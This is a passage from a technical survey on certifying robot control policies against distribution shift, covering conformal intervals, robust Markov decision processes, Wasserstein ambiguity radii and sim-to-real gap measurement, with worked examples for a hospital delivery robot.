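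| Half-cheetah (18) | 93%, width 0.49 | 98%, width 0.65 | 100%, width 1.9 |
| Ant (29) | 94%, width 3.2 | 98%, width 4.8 | 100%, width 4.3 |
| Humanoid (47) | 98%, width 2.7 | 99%, width 3.5 | 99%, width 2.8 |

The new intervals were 35 times as wide as ordinary conformal intervals for the inverted pendulum and 18 times as wide for the swimmer. Most of the extra width comes from padding, which makes every interval at least 2λβ = 0.04 wide when λ = 20 and β = 0.001, however well the networks predict. For the hopper, the new intervals were narrower than the ordinary ones and still contained nearly every score. They were also narrower than the robust conformal intervals at this allowance on four of the ten tasks: the hopper, the ant, the humanoid and a two-legged walker.

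A smaller β removes the padding but doesn't necessarily narrow the intervals. At β = 0.0001 the minimum width is 0.004, but in the test on the training distribution the average width was 0.62 for the inverted pendulum and 3.55 for the double pendulum. Conformal intervals for the same tasks were 0.0002 and 0.007 wide.

Ordinary conformal prediction fell short of 95% coverage on six of the ten tasks in the shifted test, and on four when the test states came from the training distribution. Its average coverage over the ten tasks was 94.8% with the shift and 94.7% without it. Dutta and colleagues present the six shortfalls as evidence that their method copes better with shift, but the shift didn't lower average coverage, so the comparison provides little evidence about robustness to shift.

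The shifted test also used only the uniform distribution. A worst-case test would look for the lowest-scoring starting states and begin a share ρ of the runs from them.

### Contamination above 5%

How demanding the guarantee is depends on ρ, but the experiments give no value for it. With a deterministic policy, such as one trained with DDPG, a MuJoCo simulation normally gives the same score every time it starts from the same state, so each starting state always scores above the threshold or always scores below it. If even one state scores below, the family contains a distribution that starts a share ρ of the runs from that state, and at least that share of runs scores below the threshold. For ρ above 5%, a 95% guarantee therefore requires every possible starting state to score above the threshold.

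The check runs show that this was often false. In 13 of the 30 combinations of task and β, some of the 20,000 starting states scored below the threshold. For the humanoid at β = 0.01, about 180 did. In all 13 combinations, the guarantee fails for any ρ above 5%.

A ρ below 5% avoids the problem but makes it hard for the family to include the uniform distribution used in the shifted test. Dutta and colleagues state that the family does include it. For the hopper, each box spans about half the range of each of 12 variables, so it covers at most 1/4,096 of the region. If the weights γ_j match the samples, each box gets 1/21 of the total weight. States in a box are then at least 195 times as likely under P̃ as under the uniform distribution, so the family includes the uniform distribution only if ρ is at least 99.5%.

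Giving nearly all the weight to the initial sample from the whole region would lower that figure, but the centre would then be close to a uniform distribution, which the tester could have chosen without the search.

### Three premises of the guarantee

The argument for one distribution assumes that training reaches the minimum of the average loss over that distribution. In practice, the networks are trained on a finite sample. If both layers of 50 units are hidden layers, each network for the humanoid has about 5,000 parameters, more than the 4,200 training runs. Its errors on those runs may therefore be much smaller than on new ones. Oala and colleagues make the same assumption and note that their bound holds only for the training distribution. In their experiments, intervals without padding contained 89% of the true values in a signal-recovery task and 76% in a CT-scan task.

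Even minimising the worst-case loss perfectly wouldn't be enough. Suppose a robot can start in corridor A, where it scores 5 or 15 with equal probability, or in corridor B, where it always scores 0. Let P̃ put every start in A, with ρ = 10%, λ = 20 and β = 0.001. Covering both scores in A takes an interval about 10 wide, so the loss there can't fall below about 0.010. The worst-case loss depends on B only if B's loss is higher than A's. The networks can therefore all predict 0.09 in B, missing the true score of 0. Their loss there is only 0.0081, so the worst-case loss is still at its minimum.

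Subtracting the padding of 0.02 gives a threshold of 0.07, but every run in B scores 0. If 10% of runs start in B, then 10% of all runs fall below the threshold, which is twice the guaranteed limit. So the theorem needs a stronger condition, for example that scores fall below low(x) by at most β/2 on average under every distribution in the family, not just the one with the highest loss.

The second premise is that the assumed sets contain the true distributions. Dutta and colleagues explain how to build the first set, the family of starting-state distributions. The second set holds the possible distributions of the score given a starting state. They require this set to be compact, a mathematical condition that finite sets satisfy, but give no method for choosing it. It would have to cover differences between simulation and reality, such as real pedestrians stepping aside less often than simulated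 ones.

The third premise is that the lower network can stand in for the system. Sherlock's answer is exact only for the network. If the delivery robot clips a trolley only when the trolley is within a few millimetres of one position, 200 samples from a box may all miss it. All three networks are trained on the same collision-free runs and may all predict a similarly high margin there, so nothing would trigger more sampling near that position.

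The paper also gives two accounts of where Sherlock searches for the minimum. The written algorithm initializes the explored set to the whole starting region, but elsewhere the paper describes searching only the part that sampling has explored. If Sherlock searches only that part, the contaminated share ρ can lie outside it, where low(x) may be below the threshold.

In their talk, Dutta and colleagues acknowledged three limitations: conservative coverage and intervals, "a quite particular shape of the distribution set", and many settings to tune.

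### Testing the threshold directly

A tester can keep the threshold and replace the theorem with an ordinary statistical test. Once the threshold and P̃ are fixed, the tester draws 299 fresh starting states from P̃, each time choosing a box according to the weights and then a uniformly random point inside it. If all 299 runs score above the threshold, the probability of falling below it under P̃ is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. For ρ = 4%, the contamination formula then bounds this probability at 0.96 × 1% + 4%, or just under 5%, for every distribution in the family. The bound doesn't depend on how well the networks trained, and it has a confidence level, which the theorem lacks. The networks are then used to choose a threshold that the policy is likely to meet.

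Other researchers have bounded probabilities over sets of distributions by analysing a neural network directly. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) defined verification as checking a property of a network's output for every input distribution in a set. *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) allows imprecise information about each input and about how the inputs depend on one another. The method propagates this information through a feed-forward network layer by layer to compute upper and lower bounds on the probability of a safety property. These bounds hold for all compatible input distributions and don't rely on training having reached a minimum. However, computing them requires access to the network's weights, and a physics simulator is not a feed-forward network. If applied to the predictors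 in Dutta and colleagues' method, the bounds would still not account for the gap between predicted and actual scores.

In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) mention the imprecise-network method in one sentence but take a different approach. They monitor systems such as drone swarms during operation, predict the rest of each run, and use robust conformal prediction to bound the chance of violating the specification. Their ambiguity set is a φ-divergence ball around the simulator's distribution of runs, so the tester has to supply its radius. They acknowledge that this radius is often not known exactly beforehand.

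## One unknown environment per run, or a new worst case at every step

A delivery robot's payload has the same mass throughout a run, but the draught in a corridor can change from one second to the next. The ambiguity sets described so far suit the payload, because each distribution in them supplies one environment that lasts for the whole run. Research on robust Markov decision processes starts by assuming that the transition probabilities can change at every step, always to the policy's disadvantage. Both approaches are called "distributionally robust", but they can give very different failure probabilities for the same robot.

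### Independent choices in every state

A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. These probabilities depend on the current state and action but not on how the robot reached that state. A *robust* Markov decision process replaces the known probabilities with a set of possible ones. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines policy evaluation as finding the worst result of a given policy over that set. Certifying a policy requires solving this problem. Much of the literature also covers how to find the best policy, which a tester with a finished robot doesn't need to do.

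Researchers picture the worst case as the choice of an adversary, often called nature. The set is *rectangular* if the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another. Suppose the chance of skidding is between 0 and 2% both at the lift and at the ward door. If the two chances can vary separately, the possible pairs fill a square and the set is rectangular. But if the same floor polish determines both, so they are always equal, the pairs lie on a diagonal line and the set is not rectangular.

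Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish independence between states from independence between state-action pairs. The two are equivalent for a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, but if the policy chooses at random, it matters whether the adversary sees the action before choosing the probabilities. In one of their examples, the policy can secure an expected reward of 75 if the adversary doesn't see the action, but only 55 if it does.

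### A worst case worked backwards

We can divide the robot's minute into six ten-second steps and reduce its world to three states: corridor, dock and contact with a person. In the simulator, a robot in the corridor has a 60% chance of docking in the next step, a 39% chance of staying and a 1% chance of contact. A run ends at the dock or at contact. The robot must reach the dock within six steps while avoiding contact, which is a *reach-avoid* specification.

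Let v_k be the worst-case failure probability for a robot in the corridor with k steps left. With no steps left the robot has missed its deadline, so v_0 = 1. The failure probability is 0 at the dock and 1 after contact. Working backwards from the deadline,

v_(k+1) = the largest possible value of P(contact) + P(corridor) · v_k,

over all the next-state probabilities that the set allows. With a total variation radius of 0.01, the adversary can move one percentage point of probability. Suilen and colleagues give the general rule: sort the next states by value, then move probability from the best to the worst. Here it moves from the dock to contact, which gives 59%, 39% and 2%, so v_(k+1) = 0.02 + 0.39 · v_k.

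| Steps left | Failure probability in the simulator | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 40% | 41% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 18.0% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 3.6% |

This is *robust dynamic programming*. With more states, each step requires one such maximisation per state. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) explain in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that, for total variation, searching over distributions of next states reduces to searching over a single number, so even large models are manageable.

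The calculation relies on rectangularity because it picks the worst probabilities for each state independently. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that, in general, only rectangular sets allow this method. Suilen and colleagues report that evaluating a policy takes polynomial time for convex rectangular sets but is NP-hard in general without rectangularity. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) reports that results without the assumption are less conservative but harder to compute.

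### Specifications that need memory

Some specifications depend on what happened earlier in the run. In *Data-Driven Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Nonlinear Disturbances* (Gracia, Boskos and colleagues, 2024), for example, a vehicle that drives through water must dry off on a carpet before reaching its charger. The vehicle's position alone doesn't show whether it may approach the charger, so the model needs a memory state that records whether the vehicle is wet. Every position then appears twice in the model, once wet and once dry. In general, a finite automaton reads the run one step at a time, and each state of the enlarged model pairs a physical state with an automaton state. The specification then reduces to reaching certain pairs, and robust dynamic programming applies again.

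These copies cause trouble when the unknown probabilities stay the same throughout a run. Suppose a hospital doorway has a sterile store on its left and a waste room on its right. Someone disinfects the robot partway through its run, and it must not enter the store before then or the waste room afterwards. It passes the doorway once before disinfection and once after. Each time, there is a 10% chance that an uneven tile sends it into one of the two rooms, but nobody knows how that 10% divides between them.

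If the tile sends the robot into the store with probability x, it sends it into the waste room with probability 0.10 − x. The probability of breaking the rule on at least one pass is

1 − (1 − x)(0.90 + x),

which is never more than 10%. Robust dynamic programming, however, sees two separate states, "doorway before disinfection" and "doorway after disinfection". It picks x = 0.10 for the first pass and x = 0 for the second, and returns 1 − 0.90², or 19%. No single tile behaves like that. To get the right answer, the tester has to tie the choices together across both copies of the doorway, but the set is then no longer rectangular. The 19% is still a valid upper bound, because the untied set includes every tied choice.

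A deadline has the same effect, since the number of steps left is also a form of memory. In the three-state example, the worst choice was the same at every step, so requiring the same choice in every copy would not have changed the worst case. Suilen and colleagues credit Garud Iyengar with a more general result: for a rectangular set, an adversary that must fix one choice per state does as much damage as one that can choose again at each step, provided that both the policy and the adversary look only at the current state. This result does not justify the doorway calculation, because the adversary there changes its choice in response to the memory state, which is not part of the tile's physics.

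### Small changes at every step add up

Suppose a policy never fails in the simulator, and the set allows a total variation radius of 0.001 at each step. If failure can follow from any state, the adversary can send 0.1% of the remaining runs to failure at every step. Over 500 steps, the worst-case failure probability is

1 − 0.999^500 = 39%.

The step-by-step figure over the delivery robot's 600 decisions is 45%, while a total variation ball of the same radius around the distribution of whole environments would allow only 0.1%.

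A similar argument gives a bound for policies with no finite model. Imagine the simulator and the altered process running side by side from the same start. While they agree, a radius of ρ allows us to match their next states with probability at least 1 − ρ, so they agree for all T steps with probability at least (1 − ρ)^T. The altered run can fail only if the simulated run fails or the two diverge. If p is the failure probability in the simulator, then

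worst-case failure probability ≤ p + 1 − (1 − ρ)^T.

The robot's 299 clean runs give an upper bound of 1% on p with 95% confidence. Over 600 steps, the certificate is 1.6% with a radius of 0.00001 per step and 46% with a radius of 0.001 per step.

Part of this growth is physically unrealistic, because a total variation ball allows the robot to jump from an empty corridor into contact with a person. If someone is within reach during only 20 of the steps, and the set excludes contact at all other times, the 45% falls to 2%. Suilen and colleagues note that researchers often require every member of the set to allow the same transitions. They do this to keep the computation tractable, but it also rules out impossible jumps.

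### Wind, pedestrians and payloads

An adversary that picks a new worst case at every step is a reasonable model of gusting wind, which can change strength and direction during a run. It is pessimistic, though, because the adversary picks the worst gust for the robot's current position, and wind does not respond to where the robot is. Letting the probabilities depend on the robot's position is more realistic for pedestrians, who do react to the robot.

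Choosing a new worst case at every step is the wrong model for a payload, because its mass stays the same throughout a run. The adversary could make the load heavy while the robot brakes and light while it climbs a ramp, if those are the worst choices. Averaging the probabilities over the possible masses at each step instead can be dangerously optimistic. Suppose one payload in ten is heavy, a heavy payload makes the robot slip at every corner, and two slips make it miss its deadline. On a route with two corners, 10% of runs fail. Averaging is equivalent to drawing a new mass at each corner, which gives a failure probability of only 1%.

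Adding the heavy payload's transition probabilities to the robust set removes the false optimism, but the worst case is then a robot that carries a heavy payload on every run, so the bound is 100%. This calculation ignores the fact that only one payload in ten is heavy. An ambiguity set over whole environments takes this frequency into account, and if heavy payloads could become up to twice as common, the bound would be 20%.

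Chen, Yu and Haskell (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making*, place a distribution over the unknown transition probabilities and an ambiguity set around that distribution. To keep the problem tractable, they assume that the unknowns in different states are independent, which reduces the problem to an ordinary robust Markov decision process. An unknown payload mass violates this assumption because the same mass affects the transition probabilities in every state.

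Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, keep the environment fixed within a run. They sample environments from an unknown distribution and learn a model of each, in which every transition probability lies in an interval. They then bound the risk that a policy falls short of a stated performance in a new environment. The bound accounts for both the limited number of sampled environments and the errors in each model. It assumes that the new environment comes from the same distribution as the sampled ones, so a shift in that distribution would have to be accounted for separately.

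The distinction matters even more for a policy that adapts. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions always leads to a reward and the other never does, but the policy doesn't know which is which. After each attempt, it returns to the start. With later rewards discounted by 10% per step, choosing at random every time earns 2.37 in total. A policy that chooses at random once, sees the result and then always takes the rewarding action earns 4.29. If an adversary could swap the actions after the first attempt, the learning policy would earn only 0.45. Similarly, a robot that estimates its payload from its first few movements would gain nothing from the estimate if an adversary could then change the mass.

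A tester can also combine the two kinds of uncertainty. For each payload mass, robust dynamic programming gives the worst-case failure probability over the wind. An ambiguity set over masses then limits how often each mass occurs. Suppose the failure probability is 1% for light payloads and 5% for heavy ones. If one payload in ten is heavy, the average is 1.4%. If heavy payloads could become twice as common, the worst-case average is 1.8%. If the adversary could choose the mass, the result would be at least 5%.

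### From disturbance samples to a finite model

In the three-state example, the transition probabilities were given. Gracia and colleagues instead start from recorded disturbances, such as gusts of wind. They assume that the equations of motion are known and that the disturbance at each step is drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. Their method has four stages.

1. Build a Wasserstein ball around the N recorded disturbances, with a radius large enough to contain the true distribution with confidence 1 − β.
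2. Divide the state space into small regions. For each region and action, count how many of the recorded disturbances could move the system into each other region, and how many certainly would. The counts give an interval for each transition probability.
3. Widen the resulting sets to cover every distribution in the ball. The amount is the radius multiplied by a Lipschitz constant that limits how much a change in the disturbance can change the next state.
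4. Add the memory states and run robust dynamic programming. The result is a control strategy, with a lower and an upper bound on the probability that it meets the specification from each region.

The confidence level doesn't depend on the number of regions, because all the transition sets are valid whenever the single ball contains the true distribution. Methods that estimate each transition probability separately have to divide β among the estimates, so a finer model lowers their overall confidence.

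Gracia and colleagues tested the method with β set to one in a billion. The table gives results for a pendulum that had to reach a goal safely in random wind, and for a simple vehicle with the water-and-carpet specification. The last column is the average gap between the upper and lower bounds.

| System | Recorded disturbances | Radius | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 40,000 regions | 10,000 | 0.177 | 0.744 |
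| | 100,000 | 0.056 | 0.076 |
| | 1,000,000 | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| Vehicle, 3,600 regions | 10,000 | 0.283 | 0.494 |
| | 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.210 |
| | 1,000,000 | 0.035 | 0.079 |
| | 10,000,000 | 0.012 | 0.030 |

With 10,000 samples the bounds are not very informative, and the radius shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of samples. Using every sample would also have taken too much computing time, so Gracia and colleagues replaced the samples with a few dozen representative points and enlarged the radius slightly to compensate. In the vehicle example with 100,000 samples, this cut the time to build the model from three hours to about three seconds and widened the average gap only from 0.195 to 0.210.

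In thousands of simulations, the observed success rates always lay between the bounds. However, the radius covers only sampling error, not a change in the wind after the recordings. In the original problem, the disturbance follows one distribution everywhere, but the finite model lets the adversary choose a different one in each region, which widens the bounds. Applying the method to the delivery robot would require equations for its motion and a way to bound its neural network's outputs throughout each region.

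In *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*, Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026) place the Wasserstein ball around the distribution of the next state instead of that of the disturbance. They too let the adversary choose separately at each time step. They aim to train policies by gradient methods, which is difficult because the worst-case distribution changes whenever the policy does.

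### Robustness can need fewer samples or more

Robust reinforcement learning usually has to estimate the nominal transition probabilities from data. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) asked in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* whether learning a robust policy takes more samples than learning an ordinary one. In their setting, the learner can sample a next state from the simulator for any state and action. It must find a policy whose worst-case total reward is within ε of the best achievable. A discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, so roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps matter.

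With S states and A actions, ordinary reinforcement learning needs about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a total variation radius of ρ at each state and action, Shi and colleagues proved that the robust version needs about

SA / ((1 − γ)² · max{1 − γ, ρ} · ε²).

This is never more than the ordinary number. For γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, it is a tenth as large.

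The chi-square divergence has the opposite effect. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound of about 1 + ρ/(1 − γ) times the ordinary number of samples. For γ = 0.99 and ρ = 1, that is about a hundredfold increase. The upper bound matches the lower one when the radius ρ is at least about 1 or at most about (1 − γ)². In between, the two differ by at most a factor of √(1/(1 − γ)), or 10 for γ = 0.99, so the exact number of samples needed there is still unknown.

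Chen, Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to how estimation errors affect the worst-case calculation. Under total variation, the adversary can move a share ρ of the probability from any state to the worst one. This brings the values of all the states closer together, so errors in the transition probabilities matter less. A chi-square ball changes shape with the nominal probabilities, which can amplify small errors. With a radius of 1, the formula for pass/fail outcomes gives a worst-case failure probability of zero when the nominal probability is zero, but 3.3% when it is 0.1%.

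The reduction in samples under total variation is of little use for certification, because it begins only when the assumed adversary is strong enough to ruin most long runs. It requires ρ to exceed 1 − γ, which is 0.01 for γ = 0.99. At that radius, the adversary can force a jump to the worst state in 63% of runs lasting 100 steps.

These figures also concern finding a good policy, which requires data on every action in every state. To certify one fixed policy, a tester only has to bound p and can do so by running the policy. The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of states.

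Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal (2025), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, evaluate a fixed policy using samples from the nominal model alone. For contamination, total variation and Wasserstein sets, they show that estimating the worst-case average reward per step to within ε takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about four times as many. Their proof requires that the system can get from any state to any other under every set of probabilities considered. A run that ends at the dock or in a collision violates this condition. Restarting the robot after each run would fix this, but the method would then estimate the rate of failures per step instead of the probability of failure per run.

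## How large the set should be

Every certificate so far depends on an assumed radius. The robot's 3% bound uses a total variation radius of 0.02, and its 299 runs provide no evidence for choosing 0.02 over 0.01 or 0.10. A ball around the test sample has to cover both sampling error and distribution shift, and estimating each requires different evidence.

### Adding the two allowances

With a Wasserstein distance, the tester can size the two allowances separately and add them. Carrying probability from the sample to P₀ and then from P₀ to Q is one way of carrying it from the sample to Q, so the cheapest way costs no more:

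W(sample, Q) ≤ W(sample, P₀) + W(P₀, Q).

If a radius r covers the first distance with confidence 1 − β and the shift is at most η, then a ball of radius r + η around the sample contains the deployment distribution with confidence 1 − β. The confidence level applies only to r, because η is an assumed limit.

Long and colleagues prove this for scores such as the margin. They use a stricter distance, W∞, which limits the longest move rather than the average move. Suppose the robot's 299 margins are spread evenly between 6 and 10 cm, so that the third-lowest is about 6 cm and fewer than 1% of the runs score lower. Their formula, explained below, gives r = 0.3 cm at 95% confidence. If the tester also assumes that deployment lowers no margin by more than 3 cm, the total is 3.3 cm, and at most 1% of deployment runs will have a margin below 2.7 cm.

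KL radii do not add in this way. If the failure probability starts at 1%, a KL shift of 0.02 can raise it to 3.6%, and another shift of 0.02 can raise it to 7.8%. A single shift of 0.04 from 1% can raise it only to 4.9%. A tester who uses KL should therefore bound the nominal failure probability first and then apply the worst-case formula, as in the section on reweighting.

### Sampling error in many dimensions

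How far a sample lies from the distribution that produced it depends heavily on how many quantities describe an environment. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, proved bounds on the probability of a large gap. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn turn these into a radius. For d > 2 quantities and a large enough sample, a ball of radius

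r = (log(c₁/β) / (c₂N))^(1/d)

contains the distribution behind the sample with confidence 1 − β, provided that extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. Halving the radius takes 2^d times as many runs, which is 8 times for three quantities and 1,024 times for ten.

The exponent comes from how volume grows with distance. Suppose ten quantities are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and environments fill the resulting cube evenly. If the distance between two environments is the largest difference in any one quantity, the environments within a distance t of one sample form a smaller cube of volume at most (2t)^10. Covering the whole space with 299 such cubes requires t to be at least 0.28. The average distance from an environment to its nearest sample is at least 0.26, so no weighting of the 299 samples can bring them closer than 0.26 to the true distribution.

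Fournier (2022), in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, calculated explicit constants, which earlier proofs had left unstated or very large. These constants bound the expected distance, not the distance at a given confidence. However, when distances are scaled so that the largest possible is 1, replacing one of 299 samples changes the distance by at most 1/299. By McDiarmid's inequality, adding 0.07 to the bound on the expected distance then gives a bound that holds with 95% confidence.

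| Quantities | Expected distance, 299 runs | Radius at 95% confidence | Runs for an expected distance of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 59,000 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 51 million |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 400 billion |
| 9 | 0.97 | 1 (no information) | 2 × 10^20 |

Fournier estimates that the constants for four or more quantities are at most 5.6 times too large. Better constants would help, but a lower bound with the same exponent rules out a faster rate in general. The rate can improve if the environments vary in fewer ways than their description allows, for example if floor polish determines both friction and glare. It cannot improve this way if the description includes a separate, independent disturbance for each of the robot's 600 decisions.

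The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on how quickly the tails of the unknown distribution fall away, so the tester has to assume something about the distribution to compute them. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn add that the resulting ball is larger than necessary, because the probability that it misses the true distribution is much lower than β. Even when it misses, the bound on the cost may still be correct.

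### One score instead of a whole environment

Working with margins reduces the problem to one dimension. Long and colleagues assume that the scores lie in an interval and that their density is at least m everywhere in it. The radius for W∞ is then

r = √(ln(2/β)/(2N)) / m.

The square root comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With confidence 1 − β, the observed share of scores below any threshold is within that amount of the true share, for all thresholds at once. Dividing by m converts an error in the share into an error in the score, because where scores are sparse, a threshold must move further to change the share by the same amount.

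For N = 299, β = 0.05 and m = 1 on an interval of length 1, the radius is about 0.08. This is the best case, since a density on a unit interval can be at least 1 everywhere only if it is uniform. For margins spread evenly over 4 cm, the same calculation gives the 0.3 cm used above.

A good robot's margins are spread unevenly. Suppose they range from 0 to 10 cm, but only 1% of them fall below 5 cm. On a unit scale, the density in the lower half averages 0.02, so m is at most 0.02 and the radius is at least 3.9, or 39 cm. This radius grows as near misses become rarer, so it is useless for a policy that seldom comes close to failing.

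The binomial bound needs no assumption about density. Long and colleagues show that a threshold from ranked scores can account for the same shift η. For the evenly spread margins, the tester takes the lowest of the 299, about 6 cm, and subtracts 3 cm. With 95% confidence, at most 1% of deployment runs will have a margin below 3 cm, which is slightly better than the 2.7 cm from the ball around the sample. When certifying a fixed policy, it therefore makes sense to use the binomial bound for sampling error and the radius only for shift.

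### Choosing the radius by resampling

Because the theoretical radius is so large, many researchers tune it on the data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend this and test several procedures on investment portfolios. In cross-validation, they divide the data into five parts, use four of them to choose a portfolio at each of many radii, and find the radius whose portfolio performs best on the fifth. They repeat this for each part and average the five radii. This radius leads to good decisions, but the bound that comes with them can still be too low.

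Their bootstrap procedure chooses the radius by testing the bound directly. It draws 50 new samples of size N from the data, with replacement, so each leaves out about a third of the original observations. For each sample and each radius, it computes the bound and compares it with the average cost on the observations left out. It then picks the smallest radius at which the bound met or exceeded that average in at least a fraction 1 − β of the 50 samples.

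In simulations with ten assets and 200 data sets, the bootstrap bounds were correct noticeably more often than the targets of 90% and 75%. The tuned radii shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N, much faster than the N^(−1/10) in the theory. The faster rate is plausible because the bound has to hold for only one cost, which doesn't require the ball to contain the true distribution.

A tester who tunes the radius gives up the proof. As Long and colleagues explain, the ball is no longer guaranteed to contain the distribution behind the data. The portfolio results are encouraging for average costs, but tuning is harder for rare failures. If all 299 runs pass, every resample and every set of left-out runs has a failure rate of zero. The bound at a radius of zero is also zero, so the bootstrap gives no reason to choose a larger radius.

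Resampling also cannot allow for shift, because the left-out runs come from the same simulator as the others.

### Evidence about the shift

Simulated runs contain no information about shift, so η can't be estimated from them. Long and colleagues suggest setting it from prior knowledge or additional validation data, or varying it to see how the bound changes.

Paired measurements are the most direct source of evidence for how large the set should be. The tester reproduces a real environment in the simulator, runs the policy in both and records the difference. This can expose errors in the physics, such as a wrong weight for Hickok's plastic bin. It doesn't measure how often each environment will occur, so even a perfect match to a laboratory's floors gives no information about how often floors will be mopped.

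Records from past deployments provide information about how often environments differ from the simulator by a given amount. Suppose the robot already works in 19 buildings, and the tester has measured how far each one is from the simulator. If the next building is a random draw from the same population, the chance that it is further from the simulator than all 19 is at most 1 in 20. This guarantee is marginal, and it fails if the company starts selling to a different kind of customer.

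Those distances are again hard to measure in high dimensions. With ten quantities, 299 environments recorded in a building could appear to be 0.26 away from the simulator even if the building matched it exactly. Comparing a few important frequencies is more reliable. If the wettest of the 19 buildings has wet floors in 6% of runs and nothing else differs, its total variation distance from the simulator is 0.059.

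Often the tester has only expert judgement to go on when choosing the radius, and experts judge concrete scenarios better than abstract distances. Few people could defend a KL radius of 0.02, but a facilities manager can say how wet the floors might get in a bad winter. The tester can then calculate the distance to that scenario under any of the divergences. A radius chosen to include several such scenarios can be justified by pointing to them, although it has no confidence level.

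### From single steps to whole runs

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames used paired measurements to build a full verification procedure in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022). They tested it on a four-legged robot and on the Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots at Georgia Tech. The procedure for the Robotarium had four stages.

1. Send a robot to a random position, give it a random command and record where it is one time step (0.033 seconds) later. Compare this with the prediction of a simple model that has only a forward speed and a turning rate.
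2. Take the largest error in 600 such observations, which was 0.198.
3. Add random noise to every step of the model, drawn uniformly from all errors of size up to 0.198. Test controllers on this noisy model in random layouts with fixed and moving obstacles, for up to 200 steps per run.
4. Put a controller on the real robots once it succeeds in at least 99% of simulated runs, with 95% confidence.

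The same reasoning used for the 299 clean runs applies to the second stage. If more than 0.5% of errors exceeded 0.198, a sample of 600 would include one of them more than 95% of the time. The gap of 0.198 therefore covers at least 99.5% of one-step errors with 95% confidence, and a larger set of 2,400 observations was consistent with this. The controller then completed all 40 of its test runs on the Robotarium. A separate controller, whose gap came from 100 observations, completed all ten runs on the four-legged robot.

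These results do not certify the real robots. Covering 99.5% of steps is a much weaker guarantee than covering 99.5% of runs. If errors at different steps were independent, a run of 200 steps would have a 63% chance of at least one error larger than the gap. To cover every step in 99% of runs, the gap would have to cover 99.995% of steps, which would take about 60,000 clean observations instead of 600. Those observations would also have to come from the positions and commands that occur when the controller is driving, whereas Akella and colleagues sampled them at random.

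The uniform noise is also not a worst case. Independent errors partly cancel, but a real robot with a worn wheel may always pull to the left. Without steering corrections, random errors of up to 1 mm per step typically add up to about 8 mm over 200 steps, while a constant error of 1 mm adds up to 200 mm. Both stay within the same gap, but the simulated tests would almost never produce the constant error. A worst-case calculation would let an adversary choose the error at each step, as in a robust Markov decision process.

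That adversary might be too strong here. The gap combines position in metres with heading in radians, and the model moves at most 7 mm and turns at most 0.10 radians in one step. An error of 0.198 can therefore be larger than the motion any command produces, so few controllers could pass a worst-case test with this gap.

The hardware runs are valuable direct evidence. Forty successes without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the controller fails less than about 7% of the time in layouts of that kind. A controller that failed 5% of the time would still have a 13% chance of passing all 40. Ten successes on the four-legged robot show only that it fails less than about 26% of the time, with the same confidence.

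Comparing whole runs avoids accumulating errors over steps. An earlier paper, *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022), compared the margin of a simulated run with that of a hardware run under the same test conditions. The method searches for the conditions with the largest expected difference, then subtracts that difference from the lowest expected margin in simulation. This gives a lower bound on the real robot's expected margin, which holds with a stated probability if the margin varies smoothly enough with the test conditions. However, an expected margin of 5 cm does not limit the failure rate, because many good runs can offset a few bad ones in the average.

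A tester can bound the real failure rate by bounding the share of pairs with a large difference. Suppose the delivery robot completes 59 pairs of runs, and the real margin is never more than 3 cm below the simulated one. Then, with 95% confidence, the real margin falls short by more than 3 cm in at most 5% of pairs. If 299 separate simulated runs all have margins above 3 cm, then at most 1% of simulated margins are 3 cm or less, also with 95% confidence. The real failure probability is therefore at most 1% + 5% = 6%, with a combined confidence of 90%. But if the 59 real runs all passed, they show without a simulator that the failure probability is at most 5%, with 95% confidence. Measuring the gap is worthwhile only if the result carries over to other policies, so that the team doesn't have to repeat the real runs after every change.

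### Gaps that vary from place to place

A single number for the gap has to be large enough to cover the places where the model is least accurate. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* instead fits a gap that depends on the robot's state and command, so a controller can be less cautious where the model is accurate. An earlier version of the method treated the gap as deterministic. With the resulting controller, the robot collided 44 times in 1,000 runs from one starting position in Gazebo, a robot simulator with random sensor and motor errors.

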